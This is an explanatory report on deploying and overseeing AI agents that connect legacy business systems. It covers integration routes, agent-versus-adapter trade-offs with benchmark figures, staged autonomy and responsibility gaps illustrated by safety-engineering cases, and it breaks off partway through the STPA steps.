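# Overseeing AI agents that connect legacy systems

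## What an integrating agent does and what a system of systems is

An integrating agent is an AI agent that reads from and acts on two or more computer systems so that they work together. It consists of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and software tools that the model uses to look things up and take actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) notes that the tools determine both what an agent can do and what information it can get. Companies and public bodies use integrating agents to move data between systems whose builders never planned to connect them.

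A hypothetical distributor of vehicle parts records customers' orders in an order system, tracks warehouse parts in a stock system, and issues invoices from a billing system. A different team runs each system. An agent carries 2,000 orders between the three in an eight-hour day, or 250 an hour. A clerk checking every order would have about 14 seconds for each.

Most knowledge about connecting systems like these is older than AI agents. Some of it comes from business software and some from systems-of-systems engineering, which developed around space and defence projects.

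### What makes a system "legacy"

For agent oversight, a legacy system is an older system still in use that the agent's operators cannot change, or can change only at great cost. The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, of August 2026, instead defines legacy by burden and risk, and deliberately leaves out age. A system is legacy if it crosses the "unacceptable" threshold on any one of seven criteria, which include lapsed vendor support, missing contracts, too few people who understand the system, and reliance on another legacy system. Under an earlier official definition, an estimated 28% of UK central government systems were legacy in 2024, according to a parliamentary report that Computer Weekly covered.

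The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 69 federal systems and identified the 11 most in need of modernisation. These are 23 to 60 years old, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). Eight use outdated programming languages and seven have known security weaknesses. Both Treasury systems on the list depend on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people can maintain.

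Even a system that is not in that state can be a problem for an integrating agent. A well-supported accounting package might pass all seven British criteria and still be closed to the agent's operators because the vendor controls the code, or another department owns the system and has other priorities.

### From retyping to agents

People were the first to connect separate systems, and many still do this by hand. *Agentic Nesting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes employees who switch between systems all day to copy data, reconcile it and assemble reports. Early automation transferred data in files. Mainframes ran their jobs in nightly batches, and businesses used the batch run to extract data from one system and load it into another (Hohpe, *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, 2002).

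Direct links between pairs of systems came next. Connecting every pair among *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so the distributor needs three, and a large company with 60 separate applications would need 1,770. *The Nature of the Problem*, a textbook chapter on middleware from about 2000, describes such a company as typical. Middleware reduced the number of links by adding a shared central layer to route messages and convert formats, but that layer could become a bottleneck. Robotic process automation needed no programming interfaces because its scripts imitate a user at the screen. Wang and colleagues observe that these scripts tend to break when the screen changes.

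All of this software works by rules that someone wrote in advance. An adapter, which is ordinary software that translates between two systems by fixed rules, copies the customer number from one named field to another the same way every time. An agent's model instead works out the translation during the task. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that this makes format translation nearly free. That holds for building the translation, but the result may differ from one order to the next, and there may be no written rule to inspect.

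### Four routes into a legacy system

How an agent connects to a system determines what it can read, what it can change, and which of the system's own checks still apply.

A programming interface (API) is a set of commands that a system's makers provide for other programs. The agent sends a command such as "reserve 40 of this part" and gets a structured reply. The command passes through the system's business logic, the layer that applies rules and computes results, so the agent can also get values that the database does not store. Microsoft's *System Connections* (2004) gives the example of a credit score, which depends on changing inputs, so a copy in another system can quickly go out of date. Documented interfaces are also comparatively stable because they hide the underlying data format, as Microsoft's *Functional Integration* explains. But some older systems have no API, and others have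 one whose commands do not suit the job.

Agents often reach an API through a list of ready-made tools, and a short or narrow list can leave them unable to do some things the API allows. Many of these lists follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to other software. *DADL* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools, in which 92% of the tools were bare wrappers around an API.

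Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms and compared three ways of connecting to them: a ready-made MCP tool list, the graphical screen in a web browser, and a command line from which the agent could write its own API calls. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents using the tool list completed 32.9% of tasks at an average cost of $0.51. Agents using the browser completed 72.2% at $3.29, and agents writing their own API calls completed 72.7% at $0.56. The tool lists also came last with the three other main models. They did badly mostly because they lacked commands that the tasks required, and a single general-purpose API tool closed most of the gap. The study tested models from early 2026 on modern platforms, and each task involved only one system, so the success rates do not carry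 over to an agent that moves orders between three old systems.

Where no API exists, the agent can read the legacy system's screen and send clicks and keystrokes. The system needs no modification, since the agent uses the same interface as a human user. Anthropic released a general tool for this in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes screen use as a fallback that gives up the security boundary of an authenticated API. If the agent borrows a clerk's login, it also gets all of the clerk's permissions, and the system's log records its actions under the clerk's name.

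Microsoft warned in 2004 that a changed screen disrupts fixed programs that connect to a system by reading its screens. An agent that examines the page each time may find a button that has moved, though Bechard and colleagues still describe long chains of screen actions as brittle.

Some functions work properly only on the screen. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, an agent limited to API calls had to recompute figures that a dashboard displayed, so rounding or display rules could make its answer differ from what a user would see. Another task required an administrator to act as a different user. The agent found what looked like the right command and received HTTP 200, the standard success code, but nothing changed because the function depended on browser cookies. This is a silent failure, meaning one that produces no error message. A well-formed but wrong value is another example.

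The agent may instead connect directly to the database. It can then read stored data quickly, including fields that no screen displays, but without the context that gives the data its meaning. *Integration Styles* (2003), Martin Fowler's chapter in a handbook on connecting business software, describes two oil-industry databases that define a "well" differently. In one it is a single drilled hole, and in the other it is several holes under one piece of equipment. A query that combined the two databases would run without error but give a wrong count.

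Writing to a database is riskier than reading from it. Microsoft's *Data Integration* recommends sending updates through the application's business logic, which contains the validation and integrity checks. An agent that writes directly to the stock tables bypasses those checks and might enter a reservation for minus 40 brake pads.

File exchange is the slowest route, in which one system exports a file at set times and another imports it. The agent doesn't need to know how either system works internally, and both teams can change their software freely as long as the file format stays the same. But the agent's information can be out of date by up to a full cycle. *Integration Styles* gives the example of a customer who reports a new address during the day but whose bill still goes to the old one, because the systems exchange files only at night. The agent can do only what the import accepts,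 and it may not learn that a line was rejected until hours after writing it.

### Systems of systems

Once an agent connects them, the distributor's three systems become a system of systems, which is a set of systems that work together though each can run alone and has its own management. Each member is called a constituent system. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998), the standard account, requires two kinds of independence. Operational independence means that the constituents can still do useful work when separated. If the distributor switches off its agent, the sales staff can still take orders, the warehouse can still count parts and finance can still send invoices, though staff have to retype a lot of data from one system into another. Managerial independence means that the constituents are actually run separately and at least partly for their own purposes.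 The distributor's teams have their own budgets, release dates and users to satisfy.

Engineers usually cite five characteristics under Maier's name. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems*, part of the systems engineering profession's online reference work, lists them as follows:

- operational independence
- managerial independence
- geographical distribution
- emergent behaviour, which arises from interaction between the constituents
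- evolutionary development, in which the whole keeps changing as systems join, leave or alter

*Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* traces the five characteristics to a 1996 paper by Maier. By 1998 he was arguing that only the two kinds of independence distinguish systems of systems from other large systems. Geography makes little difference to the distributor either, because the teams would not answer to each other even if its three systems were in one room.

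The agent is not a constituent system, because without the other three it would have nothing to do. The international standard that SEBoK quotes allows for elements like this, which help the constituents interact.

Systems of systems differ in how much a central authority can demand. Maier described three types, and Dahmann and Baldwin added the acknowledged type in 2008.

| Type | Central authority | The distributor would fit if... |
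|---|---|---|
| Directed | One body runs the whole for set purposes, and the constituents normally work under it | one operations chief could order all three teams to change their systems |
| Acknowledged | The whole has stated aims, a manager and resources, but each constituent keeps its own owner, funding and plans | a manager answered for the path from order to invoice and had to ask the teams for changes |
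| Collaborative | A central group agrees on rules but cannot compel anyone to follow them | outside firms owned the stock and billing systems and took part because it suited them |
| Virtual | There is no central authority and no agreed purpose | several employees had set up agents of their own and nobody had a list |

A typical agent deployment inside one company most resembles the acknowledged type, provided someone actually holds the manager's post. This is a judgement by analogy, because Maier based his scheme on cases such as air defence networks and the Internet.

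Having one chief executive above all the teams may not make such a deployment directed. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, doubts that any organisation has the authority a directed system requires, and holds that management always involves negotiation. According to Maier, people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe, and they count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that does not reliably come. SEBoK mentions the term "accidental" for systems of systems that go unclassified because nobody has noticed them. A clerk could easily create one by setting up an agent with her own login to save an hour of retyping.

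### Why the safeguards sit at the interfaces

The distributor's managers do not control the legacy stock system's code, so they cannot add a rule that refuses a second reservation for the same order. They also cannot add a field for the agent's reasons, a "pending" state for doubtful invoices, or an undo command. They have to put any safeguards where the agent meets the systems, by limiting its account, checking what it sends and what comes back, and comparing the records afterwards. Maier made the general point that when constituents are highly independent, a designer can work only with the interfaces. The constituents' existing checks are still useful, which is a reason to prefer an API or a screen to direct changes in the database.

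Much of the trouble also starts at the interfaces. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that arises from interaction between systems and can't be seen in any one of them. For example, suppose the stock system drops a reservation if nobody confirms it within two hours, and the agent confirms only after billing has issued an invoice. If billing runs three hours late, reservations lapse, other orders take the parts, and the agent tries to reserve them again. All three systems are working as their makers intended, and testing any one of them alone would find nothing wrong.

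Unclear ownership means nobody is clearly responsible for what happens between the systems. SEBoK lists the lack of a single authority first among the field's difficulties. If an error between the sales and finance systems turns an order for 4 parts into an invoice for 40, the sales team can show a correct order and the finance team can show an invoice that matches the data it received.

Interface drift occurs when the form, meaning or timing of what a system accepts or returns changes over time and its users have not taken the change into account. For example, the warehouse might start counting brake pads in boxes of ten. The quantity field still takes a whole number and the agent still enters 40, so the warehouse now sets aside 400 pads. Sommerville gives the example of managers who agree to give several months' notice of interface changes, but a team cannot notify an agent's operators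 if it does not know the agent is using its screens.

### One order through three systems

For any given fact, the distributor treats one system as the system of record, the one whose entry counts as authoritative when two disagree.

| System | Team | System of record for | The agent's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Sales | what the customer ordered, the price and the delivery address | API |
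| Stock | Warehouse | parts on hand and reservations | screen |
| Billing | Finance | invoices and customer balances | hourly file for new invoices, read-only access to the database |

At 10:05 a garage orders 40 sets of brake pads at £12.50 a set. The agent reads the order number, customer number, part number and quantity through the API. It opens the stock system's enquiry screen, types in the part number and sees that 100 sets are free. It reserves 40 against the order number, then checks the screen again and sees that 60 are free. It then adds a line to the billing file for 40 sets, totalling £500. Billing imports the file at 11:00 and creates an invoice. The agent finds the invoice number in the billing database, confirms the reservation on the stock screen, and marks the order as invoiced in the order system.

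The order spends most of that hour waiting, and during that time it exists in two systems while the third has no record of it. Just before each hourly import, the distributor has about 250 orders waiting like this. *The Nature of the Problem* describes the same gap at a very similar company, where an order passing from one system to another "has gone into limbo".

If the connection drops just after the agent submits the reservation, the agent cannot tell whether the stock system recorded it. Repeating "reserve another 40" might reserve 80 sets, while repeating "set the reservation for this order to 40" would still reserve only 40. The second instruction is idempotent, which means that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once.

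Or suppose billing rejects the line at 11:00 because finance has closed the garage's account. The stock system still holds 40 sets for a sale that will not happen, so the agent needs to cancel the reservation. A new action that offsets an earlier one is called a compensation, and a long transaction split into steps, each with its own compensation, is called a saga. The distributor's saga pairs the reservation with a cancellation and the invoice with a credit note. *The Nature of the Problem* gives the example of a front end that sends out ten transactions. If the sixth fails, the software has to reverse the five that succeeded. These ideas come from conventional software, in which programmers set the steps in advance.

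Some steps are much harder to reverse than others. A reversibility class is a label that records how far an action's effects can be reversed, and by whom. The agent can cancel a reservation by itself. Only finance can issue a credit note, and the garage may already have seen the invoice. Once the van has delivered the parts, the garage has to agree to return them. An approval gate is a point at which an action waits for a person's consent. The distributor might put one before a step like delivery, perhaps for orders above £10,000.

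At the end of the day, a program matches the day's 2,000 orders with their reservations and invoices. This is called reconciliation, which means comparing records of the same business event in different systems to find disagreements. If the agent had typed 4 instead of 40 on the stock screen and not checked the entry, no system would have raised an error, but the comparison would show 40 ordered, 40 invoiced and 4 reserved. If that happened to one order in 200, someone in the warehouse would have ten orders to correct before the vans left.

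## Deciding whether an agent should run the connection

The distributor could connect its three systems without an agent, because fixed rules could handle most of its orders. It has to decide whether to use a model at all and, if so, whether to use it once, while people are building the connection, or on every order.

That leaves four realistic designs. A programmer can write the adapter by hand. A model can write it, and people then test the code and run it unchanged. An agent can decide during each order which adapters to call and what to send. Or an agent can do the job through the systems' screens, as a clerk would.

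| Design | What the distributor can test beforehand | When an interface changes | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written adapter | every rule | stops if a field disappears, carries on if only the meaning changes | programmers' time to build and repair, almost nothing per order |
| Model-written adapter, then frozen | every rule, in code that someone still has to review | the same, but a model can draft the repair | a small model fee, people's time to review, almost nothing per order |
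| Agent that calls adapters | each adapter fully, the agent's choices only by sampling | the agent may find a way round the problem, rightly or wrongly | a model fee and a delay on every order |
| Agent that uses screens | only samples of its work | often copes with a moved button, may misread a changed label | usually the highest fee and the longest delay |

A fixed adapter that converts an order correctly today will convert the same order correctly tomorrow, but an agent may not, so its success on a test order is only evidence about its error rate. If the agent handles *n* test orders without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 orders, the distributor needs about 3,000 test orders without a mistake, and has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

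### Translating every message or writing the code once

In *SAGAI-MID*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compared a model that translates each message with a model that writes an adapter. The SAGAI-MID middleware intercepts a request on its way to a service and converts it from the sender's format to the receiver's. An ordinary program first lists structural differences, such as text where the receiver requires a number. A language model then looks for differences in names and units.

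In direct mode, the model matches the corresponding fields and then converts the data itself, message by message. In code-generating mode, it writes a Python function to do the conversion. The middleware tests the function on sample input, stores it, and uses it for later messages without calling the model again.

Six models from OpenAI and xAI each attempted ten tasks in both modes, with and without safeguards, three times per setup, for a total of 120 runs per model. In one task, a weather service moves to a new version that nests its fields differently, reports Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, and writes times as a count of seconds. A run passed only if the whole output matched a reference answer, with a tolerance of 0.01 on numbers. The pass rates below are averages over the six models.

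| Task | Direct | Code-generating |
|---|---|---|
| Four simple tasks: different capitalisation, nested data, missing optional fields, a list in place of a single value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Combining several sensors | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Converting a date format | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Weather service, old version to new | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| All kinds of mismatch together | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Renaming measurements to fit a standard | 0.50 | 0.56 |
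| Sensor readings with a unit conversion | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Individual models passed 70% to 87% of their runs in direct mode and 73% to 90% when writing code. The pass rates are similar, but errors are easier to catch before go-live when the model writes code. A programmer who tests a faulty adapter on 50 old orders will probably find the problem. In direct mode, the model converts each order afresh, so it can pass the same 50 and still get the next one wrong.

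The models nearly always picked the right fields. Most errors were wrong values in those fields, which are silent failures. SAGAI-MID's first safeguard checks the output against the receiver's format, but a quantity of 4 passes that check even if the correct value is 40. If the check fails, the middleware has the model generate several mappings and takes a majority vote. Its last resort is a set of fixed rules. These safeguards had little effect on pass rates overall, and on one task GPT-5 did slightly worse with them. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar format check for agents' output and presents it as a way to make that output deterministic. The paper reports no tests, and the SAGAI-MID results suggest that such a check ensures the right format but not the right values.

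With storage switched off for the benchmark, the models took 9 to 104 seconds on average, compared with less than a millisecond for a fixed adapter. The distributor gets an order every 14.4 seconds, so the fastest model in direct mode would just keep up, while GPT-5 would need to run six conversions at once. Fees for all 120 runs ranged from $0.18 to $6.25 depending on the model, or 0.15 to 5.2 cents a run. The cheapest model was also the most accurate.

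Ten tasks with three runs each are a small sample, and the tests covered only one modern data format sent over the web, with no screens or batch files. Larsen and Moghaddam also warn that running model-written code safely requires an isolated environment. All six models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably score higher, but even a pass rate of 0.99 would leave the distributor with 20 wrong orders a day.

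SAGAI-MID took its two modes from *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability* (Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), which had twelve open models convert 222 records of farm field boundaries. When the task only involved rearranging data, the best model was more accurate converting the records directly (at least 99% correct) than writing code to convert them (89% to 93%). When the task also required converting hectares to acres, every direct attempt by every model failed, while the best model's code was right 75% of the time. The scoring required an exact match on long decimals, so some of the failures may have been trivial. Even so, both experiments are a good reason to keep arithmetic in code.

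Neither experiment shows that a model is cheaper than a programmer. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that model fees replace developers' time but give no figure for that time, and Falcão and colleagues say the comparison has yet to be made. *DADL* cites some evidence on how much repair generated code needs. In a system that generates tool servers from API descriptions, automated repair raised the success rate from 76% to 94.2%.

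### Agents with adapters and agents at the screen

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends putting adapters between agents and legacy systems, in *AGENTREL06-BP01 Develop agent-based integrations with existing or legacy systems*. The agent calls a tool, and the adapter behind it does whatever the old system requires, such as a database query, a batch file or actions on a screen. The legacy system stays as it is. The adapter also turns each system's error codes into a few common types and limits the rate of requests, because older systems were built for the pace of human users.

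AWS's examples of common types are all technical faults: a timeout, a failed login, too many requests and an unavailable system. The distributor would need another type for business refusals, or the agent might keep resubmitting a billing line for an account that finance has closed. A companion page, *Legacy system integration*, puts agents that call legacy systems without adapters at the lowest of five maturity levels. It also recommends a fallback for each system, such as a queue that holds transactions during an outage. The advice is plausible, but AWS gives no test results for it and sells several of the products it recommends.

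The adapters can be narrow, because the distributor knows in advance which few commands an order requires and can provide exactly those and test each one. In the tests by Bechard and colleagues, a single general-purpose tool that could send any API request beat ready-made lists of commands and cost only $0.15 a task with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but most of those lists were short of commands. Bechard and colleagues also let agents save notes on procedures that had worked, which took the agents partway towards a fixed adapter and cut the average cost on one platform from $0.78 to $0.44.

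Agents used to do clearly worse through screens than through APIs. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports that the strongest agents now do about equally well through either. Other comparisons depend heavily on which commands the non-screen agent has. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested screen and command-line agents on the same 440 desktop tasks. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%, but the command-line figure rose to 69.3% with an extended set of commands.

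Work that crosses several applications may be harder. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), screen agents on phones completed at most 11% of such workflows, apparently because each screenshot showed only one app and the agents lost track of the others. The study tested fairly small models on tasks chosen to favour the command line, so the best current agents probably do much better.

Screen agents are still slow. On 343 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), they succeeded more often than a command-line agent but took an average of 288 or 622 seconds per task, depending on the model, compared with 141 for the command-line agent. If each of the distributor's orders took 288 seconds, 2,000 orders would take 160 hours, or 20 agents working eight hours each. An old stock system might not accept 20 sessions at once. At the prices Bechard and colleagues recorded for screen agents, $0.43 to $3.97 a task,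 the orders would cost $860 to $7,940 a day.

The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that agents use structured calls wherever they are adequate and operate screens as a fallback, with the same policies and records for both. One reason is that an API call specifies the requested action, whereas the effect of a click depends on timing, window layout and hidden state.

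### Changes an agent should absorb and changes that should stop the work

The best argument for an agent is that it can keep working after changes that break a fixed adapter. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* argues that each new version of an interface requires new code, more tests and more coordination, so organisations never build many of the connections they could use. An agent can read the current documentation and work out which new field corresponds to the old one. The paper describes reducing weeks of engineering to a few prompts, with particular benefits for charities and local governments that have few IT staff. It also cites rapid progress on WebArena, a test of web tasks, where the best score rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%.

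For a small organisation whose vendor changes its software without notice, those changes could be reason enough to use an agent. If the stock screen changes over a weekend and the only programmer left last year, an agent may keep orders moving on Monday morning.

But the paper is a position paper, and WebArena scores measure how well agents use websites, not how well they cope when a familiar one changes. SAGAI-MID's weather task comes closer to testing that, since it involves a new version of a service. The models passed 56% of those runs when working directly and 78% when writing code. Those rates are impressive for software that nobody had adapted to the new version, but too low for handling invoices.

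Some changes should also stop the work. Suppose that when the warehouse switches to counting in boxes of ten, it also renames the "quantity" field "packs". A fixed adapter finds no quantity field and stops. Orders pile up at 250 an hour until someone phones the warehouse and learns of the change. An agent might reasonably conclude that "packs" is the new name for quantity, enter 40 for an order of 40 pads, and reserve 400, with no error message to alert anyone.

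SAGAI-MID carries the same risk by design. Its last safeguard matches fields by how similar their names are and, according to Larsen and Moghaddam, "never fails". They argue that in live use a failed conversion is worse than a best-effort one. That may be true of a weather display, but a wrong invoice does much more harm than one delayed by a failed conversion.

Fixed adapters can also miss a change in meaning. If the warehouse changes how it counts but keeps the name "quantity", the adapter keeps running. SAGAI-MID's stored code does too, because the middleware chooses it by the two formats and neither has changed. An agent might do better if the new unit appears on the screen. Bechard and colleagues describe a field in a business system, `so_required`, in which the value 1 allows invoices *without* a sales order, the opposite of what its name suggests. An agent recorded this in its notes,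 whereas a programmer going by the name alone could easily have misread the field.

A reasonable compromise is to let a model draft the repair but not put it into use. When a format changes unexpectedly, the connection stops and the model proposes a new mapping. Someone asks the warehouse what "packs" means before approving the mapping. Orders wait for perhaps an hour or two. This arrangement is an inference from the translation experiments, which did not test it, and it works only if the change is detected.

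### From read-only to proposing to acting

If the distributor does want an agent to do some of the work, it can start by giving the agent read-only access, then let it propose actions for a clerk to carry out, and only later let it act. Maier set out four design principles that help in planning these stages. Like his types of system, they apply here by analogy, not because anyone has tested them with agents.

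Maier's principle of stable intermediate forms comes from construction, where a half-finished building should be able to support itself. Each stage should work, cover its costs and keep enough support to continue. A read-only agent can meet that standard by listing orders whose reservations and invoices don't match. If the project goes no further, the distributor still has a useful tool. Maier adds that removing a component should not destroy what the whole system does. Air defences can fall back on a gunner with binoculars, and the distributor's clerks should be able to go back to retyping, which they would probably need to practise occasionally.

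Policy triage means choosing carefully what to control. A team will fail if it tries to control more than it has authority over, but the systems won't work together if it controls too little. Maier's example is the MPEG video standard, which specified how to decompress video but left compression to competing firms. The distributor's manager might require all three systems to store the order number and the warehouse to announce changes in how it counts, and leave everything else to the teams. The manager can use the read-only stage to check whether those are the right requirements.

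Clerks' time has to be rationed similarly once the agent starts making proposals. A clerk who takes a minute per proposal can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so a trial on all 2,000 daily orders would need more than four clerks. One clerk checking about a quarter of the orders would reach the 3,000 faultless cases in just over six days if nothing went wrong.

Maier also held that the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers are at the interfaces. During the read-only stage, the distributor can record what the agent would have sent and compare it with what the clerk did send. An error such as 4 in place of 40 does no harm at this stage because the agent's entry is never sent. At the proposing stage, the clerk should see the exact part, quantity and unit that will go into the stock system, because a summary could hide an error. Before the agent acts alone, the adapter needs to enforce whatever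 checks the clerk was making.

*DADL* describes a file that can help with these stages. It lists every request an adapter can make and labels each tool "read", "write", "admin" or "dangerous", so the distributor could start with the "read" tools alone. People have to assign the labels because a request's technical type is a poor guide to its effects, and the agent's permissions still have to enforce the labels.

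The last principle, ensuring cooperation, is that voluntary collaboration needs incentives. Sales gains the most from faster invoicing, while the warehouse has to clear up bad reservations and finance has to issue credit notes. Either team could lose patience and withdraw the agent's access. Early on, the agent could give the warehouse a daily list of reservations that no longer have a live order, and finance a list of lines that billing is likely to reject. These lists would give both teams a reason to agree to the later stages, when the agent's mistakes start taking up their time.

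### The distributor's choice, step by step

The garage's order for 40 sets of brake pads needs no judgement at any point.

| Step | Rule for an ordinary order | Case that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order | copy the order, customer and part numbers and the quantity | the customer has written "same as last time" in the notes |
| Check the stock | look up the part number and read the free quantity | 40 sets ordered, 30 free |
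| Reserve the parts | if enough are free, set this order's reservation to the quantity ordered | an urgent order needs the same parts |
| Add the billing line | multiply quantity by price | the customer disputes the price |
| Find the invoice | search for the order number after the hourly import | billing has rejected the line |
| Confirm and close | if the invoice and order totals match, confirm the reservation and mark the order as invoiced | the totals differ |

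Fixed adapters suit the order and billing systems, and a model could draft both adapters. The stock system can be used only through its screen, but the sequence of entries is always the same, so a script can make them as long as it checks that the screen shows the right part and stops if the screen looks different. If the warehouse redesigned its screens every month, an agent might be worth its extra cost at that step.

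Suppose 5% of orders, or 100 a day, don't fit the rules. The adapters should set these aside rather than guess. An agent can then collect the facts from all three systems and propose what to do, such as sending the 30 sets now and the other 10 next week. A clerk would have nearly five minutes to review each one, instead of the 14 seconds that checking every order would allow. Even if the agent worked only through screens, the daily cost at the same prices would be $43 to $397.

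The case for an agent would be stronger if half the orders arrived as free-text emails, because an agent would have to interpret them before an adapter could process them. A firm that handles 20 orders a day and plans to replace its stock system next year might skip adapters and let an agent fill in the screens, with a clerk checking every entry before submitting it.

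## Assigning responsibility for what happens between systems

Whether the distributor uses adapters, an agent or both, someone has to be responsible for an order while it moves between systems. Suppose a garage phones on Thursday because its brake pads have not arrived. Sales finds a correct order, and finance finds a correct invoice, issued on Tuesday. The warehouse finds an unconfirmed reservation, which its staff would not have picked. The employee who set up the agent finds a log entry marked "confirmed", because the agent pressed the right key, but its session on the stock screen timed out at that moment and the confirmation did not go through. Nobody was responsible for noticing that an invoiced order had been sitting in the warehouse for two days.

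Most of the evidence on how such gaps arise comes from defence, heavy industry and health care, and it applies to agents only by analogy.

### What practitioners complain about

INCOSE's *SoS Pain Point Survey Results* (2012) lists 65 complaints, or "pain points", from 38 people who work on systems of systems (SoS). INCOSE is the International Council on Systems Engineering, a professional association, and its working group let each respondent describe up to three. These were the main groups:

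| Pain point | Number out of 65 |
|---|---|
| No authority or funding for the whole | 12 |
| Constituent systems that serve their own purposes | 9 |
| Interdependencies that nobody knows about or can analyse | 7 |
| Capabilities and requirements | 6 |
| Leadership | 5 |
| Testing, validation and learning | 5 |
| Lack of shared principles and examples | 5 |
| Emergent behaviour | 4 |

Lack of authority ranks first, but 94% of the respondents worked in defence and 86% were in the United States. All 12 complaints about authority concerned arrangements specific to the military. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about a parts business. In *System of Systems Pain Points*, a later presentation of the results, Dahmann suggests that the same conflicts occur outside defence with fewer organisational constraints.

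The comments on constituent systems are easier to apply here. One respondent wrote that these systems change to suit their own goals, "usually with little regard for the impact on SoS goals or behaviors". Another pointed out that systems with different owners may exchange data reliably and still cause problems because the organisations work differently. At the distributor, finance might treat an invoice as a completed sale, while the warehouse treats an unconfirmed reservation as something the customer may not want. Dahmann adds that there may be no money or authority to test the systems as a whole.

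### Boundaries, overlaps and unannounced changes

In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, Leveson (2004) explains how such arrangements lead to accidents even when no component fails. She treats safety as a control problem. A controller (a person, team or program) gives commands to a process, receives feedback about it, and keeps a model of its current state. Accidents happen when that model is wrong or when several controllers do not coordinate.

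Coordination is hardest in two kinds of place, according to work by Leplat that Leveson draws on. One is the boundary area, where one controller's responsibility ends and another's begins, and each may leave a task to the other. At one iron and steel plant, a broken signal that was meant to tell transport workers the state of the blast furnace went unrepaired because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. The distributor has a similar boundary where billing rejects a line. Finance may assume that the agent will deal with it, while the agent's operators may assume that finance will.

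In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same thing. Leplat found that 67% of the steel industry's technical incidents with material damage happened where activities overlapped, though these were a small share of all activity areas. Leveson, who reports this finding, does not give the number of incidents, and places where departments work side by side may be more dangerous for other reasons too. Reservations are an overlap area at the distributor. A warehouse worker might cancel one to serve a customer at the counter, and the agent might then find it missing and make it again.

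Distance from a common manager seems to make both problems worse. Leveson cites Faverge's suggestion that communication gets harder and risk rises with the number of management levels between workers and the first manager they share. She gives the loss of a Milstar satellite as an example. Nobody had tested the launch vehicle's software with the actual data tape, because everyone assumed someone else was doing it.

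Leplat also described "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of a system changes and related parts do not. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept the same inertial reference software. Communication often fails at the same time. One factor in the 1998 loss of contact with SOHO, a space-based solar observatory, was that nobody told the operators about a change to a gyroscope procedure. Interface drift, like the warehouse's switch to boxes of ten, is also asynchronous evolution.

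### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, the weather was clear, and the same radar plane was controlling both flights. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey found that all the equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft.

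An Army base controlled the helicopters' flights and an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. Fighters normally had to check the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters were officially exempt because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

The two services' radios had also evolved separately. The fighters had new anti-jamming radios and the helicopters did not, so the helicopters stayed on a different frequency, which the operation's commander understood to be a safety measure. The written orders told F-15 pilots to turn off the anti-jamming mode when talking to several types of aircraft with older radios, but did not list Black Hawks. Helicopter pilots later testified that they had complained six months earlier about fighters locking radar onto them, and had asked for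 a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

The surveillance officer aboard the radar plane thought she was responsible for tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. Leveson recounts that the controller for the area north of it thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too. The fighter pilots twice reported an unidentified contact, and nobody on the radar plane told them that friendly helicopters were in the area.

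Officials disagreed about who could have stopped the attack. The air commander testified that the senior officer on the radar plane, known as the Airborne Command Element, had no authority over such encounters. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) concluded that the officer did, and that the pilots should have reported the unknown aircraft to that officer. About a week before the attack, the director of operations had repeated this rule orally after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. The accident board never learned of this reminder.

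Clearer responsibilities might not have saved the helicopters. The lead pilot misidentified them after a single fast pass, and his wingman could not identify them but did not tell him so. But several of the missing safeguards would have taken little effort. One of the hundreds of corrections made afterward was to put the helicopters' flight times in the daily orders.

The military investigated 14 officers and tried one, who was acquitted. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. Leveson observes that the more investigators learn about an accident, the harder it becomes to hold one person or part responsible. This is a good reason for an organisation to assign duties before anything goes wrong.

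### Mapping control with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns Leveson's theory into a procedure for finding such gaps in advance. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe four steps in their handbook:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough.
2. Draw the controllers, with control actions (their commands) pointing down and feedback pointing up.
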